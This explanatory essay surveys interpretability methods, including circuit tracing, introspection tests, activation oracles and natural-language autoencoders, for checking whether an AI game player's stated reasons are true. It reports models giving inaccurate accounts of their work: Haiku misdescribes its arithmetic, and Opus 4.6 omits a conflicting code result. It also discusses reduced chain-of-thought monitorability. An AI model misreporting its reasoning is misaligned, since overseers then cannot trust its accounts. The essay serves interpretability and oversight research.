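Dixit voters can't see the reason for a clue before they vote. But the organiser could show one group the machine's explanations from earlier rounds and test whether they find its later cards more often than a group that saw only the cards and clues. If the machine draws on films to choose its clues, the first group should do better. If it produces "Let it go" out of habit and its explanation then cites *Frozen*, the first group will start looking for Disney characters that aren't there.

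Any explanation that describes the machine's habits well can pass this test, even if another model wrote it. The test would also have to take place outside the match, because a storyteller scores nothing once everyone has learned to interpret its clues.

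## Checking an explanation against the model's internal activity

To find out whether the machine really got from the snow to "Let it go" by way of Elsa, an organiser has to examine what happens inside it between receiving the card and producing the clue. This requires access to its weights, the numbers it learned in training.

### Reading and altering a network

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through layers that each change the numbers. After the last layer, it has a probability for every possible next word. The intermediate numbers are its activations, which Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares to activity in the brain.

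One of these numbers seldom means much on its own, because the same artificial neuron takes part in many unrelated tasks. Researchers therefore look for features, patterns that tend to appear with one recognisable idea, such as Texas. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used features to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, arrives at its answers. The method is known as circuit tracing:

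1. They trained a substitute for part of the model, in which 30 million features do the work of the neurons. They labelled features by looking at the texts in which each one was active.
2. For a given prompt, they calculated which features influenced which others and drew the most important links as a diagram.
3. They went back to the original model, suppressed or swapped some of the features, and checked whether the output changed as the diagram predicted.

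For example, Haiku correctly completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The diagram contained a route from Dallas through Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skipped Texas. The researchers then replaced the features for Texas with those for California, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland. Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California, although the prompt still mentioned Dallas. Texas had therefore been a real step on the way to the original answer.

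Without the swap, the evidence would have been much weaker. A Texas feature might be active because the prompt is about Dallas, yet contribute nothing to the answer. Similarly, a card with a cloaked woman in the snow might activate an Elsa feature in any model that knows *Frozen*, whatever clue the model gives. Finding the feature shows only that the idea was present, but if suppressing the feature makes the clue disappear, the idea probably helped to cause the clue.

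The method often fails to find anything useful. The substitute reproduces the model imperfectly and does not explain how the model selects the earlier words it uses. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published were successes. At that rate, an organiser would get no satisfying insight into about three clues in four.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

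In one successful case, the researchers gave Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before Haiku had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected Haiku to improvise, choosing a word that rhymed and made sense only when it reached the end of the line.

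Several interventions support this. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku changed the middle of the line too, replacing "like a" with words that could lead to "habit". They also suppressed both planned words and added a feature for "green" from another poem, which changed the ending only when they did it at the line break.

They then added "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and Haiku ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. In one poem, the first line ended in "light" and Haiku had originally ended its line in "night". With "green" added, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme. The 70% figure may be slightly too high, since one of the successes they print for "rabbit" ends in "hare".

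A model can settle on an idea first and then write a phrase that leads to it. A storyteller's explanation, "I thought of Elsa and then looked for a line from the film," would describe something such models can do. But Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they could not tell whether Haiku had not planned the others or their tools had missed the plan.

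Research on other models has found similar but limited planning. *What's the plan?* (2026) compares several language models and describes planning circuits that resemble Haiku's. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* uses a strict standard for planning, which requires the model's representation of a planned word to cause both that word and the earlier words that prepare for it. For example, a model that plans to write "accountant" must write "an" before it, not "a". Some models met this standard in simple cases. When writing couplets, models often identified a rhyme in advance, but even large ones seldom planned far ahead.

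Writing a four-word clue requires predicting which voters will understand it, but little of the planning that goes into a rhyme. A model can plan a rhyme without predicting anything about its readers.

### A false account of a sum

Haiku explained its arithmetic less well. It answered 95 when asked for 36 + 59 in one word. When asked how it got this, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1, and then adding the tens.

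The diagram showed a different method. One group of features estimated that the sum was near 92. Another computed the last digit, using a feature that acts like an entry in a memorised table saying that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together these lead to 95. The researchers found the same features whether they gave Haiku the bare sum or asked for it in conversation, so Haiku had not switched to the school method in conversation.

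To test whether the table feature controls the last digit, the researchers used a journal citation in which the feature is also active. Haiku has to work out the year of volume 36. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so volume 36 appeared in 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for 9 + 9, Haiku's answer changed to 1998.

This is good evidence that Haiku uses the table. The evidence that it never carries a 1 is less direct, because the diagram leaves out parts of the model, which could include a carrying step. But the route in the diagram reaches 95 without carrying. The explanation was partly right, since Haiku did combine the 6 with the 9.

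Lindsey and colleagues suggest that Haiku learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process. A person asked the same question would probably describe the school method too. Nisbett and Wilson similarly thought that people explain a choice by giving the reason that people usually give.

The only evidence against Haiku's explanation came from inside the model. A panel would have accepted the explanation, and it might even have passed a test based on prediction. Someone who believed it would expect Haiku to get other sums right, and for ordinary sums the method Haiku described gives the same answers as the one it used.

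### Training models to describe themselves

Models can give more accurate accounts of some of their choices. Plunkett, Reddy and Morris (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, trained models to give particular weights to the attributes of the options they were choosing between. When asked what weights they were using, the models reported them accurately. Further training made the reports more accurate, including those about other complex decisions that the researchers had not trained the models to make.

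The design resembles the study in which people chose between homes, but here the researchers knew the right answer because they had given the model its preferences. The result is some reason to believe a player that says it prefers film references to descriptions. It is weaker evidence that the player could say why it thought of *Frozen* on seeing a particular card, because a general preference doesn't determine which clue the player thinks of.

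Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, tried to teach models directly about their internal activity. They used existing inspection methods to work out what a model's features represented, how parts of its activity affected one another, and which input words had influenced its output. They then trained models on tens of thousands of these explanations and asked them new questions.

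A model generally learned to explain itself better than a different model learned to explain it, even when the other model was much more capable. This begins to meet Nisbett and Wilson's standard of doing better than an observer. It also gives an organiser some reason to ask the player itself rather than a more capable model. But the training answers came from other inspection tools, so a player trained this way may learn those tools' mistakes.

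Another approach is to add a concept to a model's internal activity and test whether the model can report it. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) added the pattern of activity for a known concept to a model's activations and asked the model what it noticed. The concept appeared nowhere in the text, so the model couldn't find it by rereading the conversation. Some models noticed the concept and named it correctly, but not often. The strongest did so in about 20% of trials, according to a summary of the paper.

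The low rate may partly reflect models' default behavior. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports moderate detection rates and no false alarms across a range of prompts. Detection improved by about 50% after removing activity connected with refusing requests, and by about 75% after adding a trained pattern. The models evidently had some information about their own activity that they did not normally report.

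However, a model can notice an influence without being able to identify it. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with large open-source models. The models could detect that something unusual had happened even when they could not reliably identify it, and they made up a concept instead. A Dixit player with this ability might correctly report that something besides the card had influenced its clue, but attribute the influence to the wrong remark.

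### Turning activity into text

An organiser could also have a second model, rather than the player, interpret the player's activations. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models that answer questions in ordinary language, with another model's activations inserted at marked places in the question. Their training includes answering yes-or-no questions, predicting the words before and after a passage, and answering questions about the instructions the other model received.

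An organiser might ask an oracle whether the storyteller was thinking of *Frozen*, but the question suggests an answer, which the oracle can then elaborate on. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by about 10% in either direction. Some oracles also confidently invented answers.

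Their main tool therefore takes no question. It consists of two models that start as copies of the one under inspection:

1. The first receives a single list of activations and writes a description of it, usually four or five short passages.
2. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the original list of numbers.
3. Training rewards the first model for descriptions that help the second, and corrects the second when its numbers are wrong.

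If *h* is the original list, *ĥ* the rebuilt one and *h̄* the average list, the tool's score is

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

The score is 0 if the rebuilt lists are no closer to the originals than the average list would be, and 1 if they match exactly. The tools scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on three Claude models. A description with a good score must contain information about the activations, whereas an explanation that a panel finds convincing may not.

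The description can still contain false statements. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects that the score is computed by comparing lists of numbers, without checking whether the description's claims are true. If the tool describes the storyteller's activity as "a woman in a cloak, snow, the film *Frozen*", the cloak and the snow might be enough to rebuild most of the numbers, even if the film had nothing to do with them.

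Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their tools made false claims about the input at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. In one case, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The tools were right more often about general themes than about specific details, and claims that recurred from one word to the next were also more likely to be true. This is a problem in Dixit because a referee who relied on this pattern would believe "winter" and "a lonely woman" but doubt "*Frozen*", which is the part that needs checking.

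### Checking the descriptions

These tools write fluent text about what another model is doing, so their output needs checking, like the player's own explanation. One way to check it is to test the tools on questions whose answers researchers already know. On a classification test, the tool for Claude Opus 4.6 improved only from 83% to 86% during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say a model given the original text would probably do well on all their tests of this kind, so the results don't show that reading the activations gave the tool any advantage.

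Another way to check a description is to compare it with evidence from a different method. In one conversation, a user asked Opus 4.6 to run code for a sum whose answer was 491. The researchers had rigged the code to return 492, but the model reported 491 and did not mention the difference. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and was relying on that. Circuit tracing supported this. It found an "ends in 91" feature that was active before the code ran and had more influence than the false result.

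The most convincing check is to edit a description of the model's activity and see whether its behaviour changes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about the carrot with Opus 4.6. The description of the model's activity at the line break mentioned a rabbit and included some invented lines of verse. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", rebuilt the activations from both versions, and added the difference to the model's activity. When the change was strong enough, the line stopped ending in "rabbit" and often ended in "mouse" or "house". The procedure worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd, such as one that ended "a mouse in a house of a cat".

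Adding the idea of a mouse might make a model write "mouse" whatever it had been planning. A second experiment avoids this problem. Researchers asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number but included a note saying it would be rewarded for even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description of the model's activations and altered the activations to match, it became much more likely to give an odd number. Changing the activations randomly had less effect. The description had therefore captured something that influenced the choice. The behaviour itself was fragile, though, and did not appear in the public version of the model.

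A description can also reflect the tool more than the model it describes. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only when the activations contain something the transcript doesn't. Activation oracles have passed a test of this kind by recovering secrets that researchers had trained into a model and that never came up in its conversations. But if the tool in a Dixit match detects snow and a cloak, it may supply the link to *Frozen* itself. Its explanation would then be fluent but only partly based on information about the model that made the choice.

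Newer work has reduced some of these errors. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) first reconstruct the text behind an activation, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction, which people can inspect. Across six kinds of text, this method outperformed the best earlier one by up to 17.1 percentage points in recovering the gist and up to 9.3 in recovering details.

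Tools that interpret activations can also miss information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes oracles that, after further training, fail to report a concept that is present in the activations. So if a tool's output never mentions *Frozen*, that is weak evidence that the storyteller wasn't thinking of it.

Oracles also give no indication of how sure they are. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026) compared five ways to estimate this, using models with a secret word that never appeared in their output. When the person checking could list the possible answers, the best method was to have the oracle score each one. Otherwise, the best method was to measure how well twenty of its answers agreed. A referee could use the first method with a list of films, as long as many of them have nothing to do with snow.

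Anthropic already uses such tools to some extent. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used theirs to investigate Opus 4.6 before its release, but they suggest treating its descriptions as hypotheses to test with other methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey wrote that it was becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly, because models may do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A referee who reads a player's chain of thought may therefore see less and less of its reasoning.

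### Suppressing Elsa

With the right access, an organiser could test the *Frozen* explanation like this:

1. Run the storyteller 100 times on the original card and count the clues that refer to the film.
2. Find the features for Elsa by using other pictures and texts about her, just as the California features came from a prompt about Oakland. Check that they are active before the storyteller writes its clue.
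3. Suppress them at that point and run the storyteller another 100 times.
4. In a further 100 runs, suppress some unrelated features that were equally active.

If the film comes up in 30 of the original runs, 3 of the runs without Elsa and 29 of the control runs, Elsa probably helped to produce the clue. If the film still comes up 30 times without her, the explanation is in doubt, especially if replacing the snow on the card made the clue disappear. The storyteller would then seem to have gone straight from the snow to the phrase.

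The same method can test the choice of card. The organiser shows the storyteller all six cards and suppresses the thought of Elsa while the storyteller chooses. If the storyteller now tends to play a different card, the thought of Elsa affected the choice. If it plays the same card with a different clue, the thought affected the clue but not the choice of card.

Swapping features would give better evidence than only suppressing them. The organiser could replace the Elsa features with Mary Poppins features and see whether the storyteller starts quoting "A Spoonful of Sugar", similar to getting Sacramento from a question about Dallas. However, the new features might also push the storyteller towards that song directly, as with the mouse.

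If nothing changes, the organiser should be cautious about calling the explanation false. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also replaced Opus 4.6's activations at the line break completely, and the rhyme stayed the same. The same replacement in Haiku, at a layer where earlier research had located the plan, consistently produced "mouse". The organiser may have picked the wrong layer, or the storyteller may have another way to reach the clue, like Haiku's shortcut from Dallas to Austin.

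In their Dixit experiments, Balepur, Kommers, Ahuja and their colleagues studied the models' clues, votes and written reasoning, but did not run a test like this. Lindsey and colleagues mention earlier work that found evidence of planning inside models that play games, but a Dixit clue is much more like a rhyme than like a move in most other games.

Someone could start with Gemma 3 27B, whose coached clues were as well balanced as people's. Its weights are public, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained one of their description tools for it in a day and a half on 16 specialised chips. But they used text, so someone would first have to check that the tool works when the model is given a picture. An outside organiser can't run any of these tests on a closed model such as Claude or GPT, and would have to ask the company to inspect its own model.
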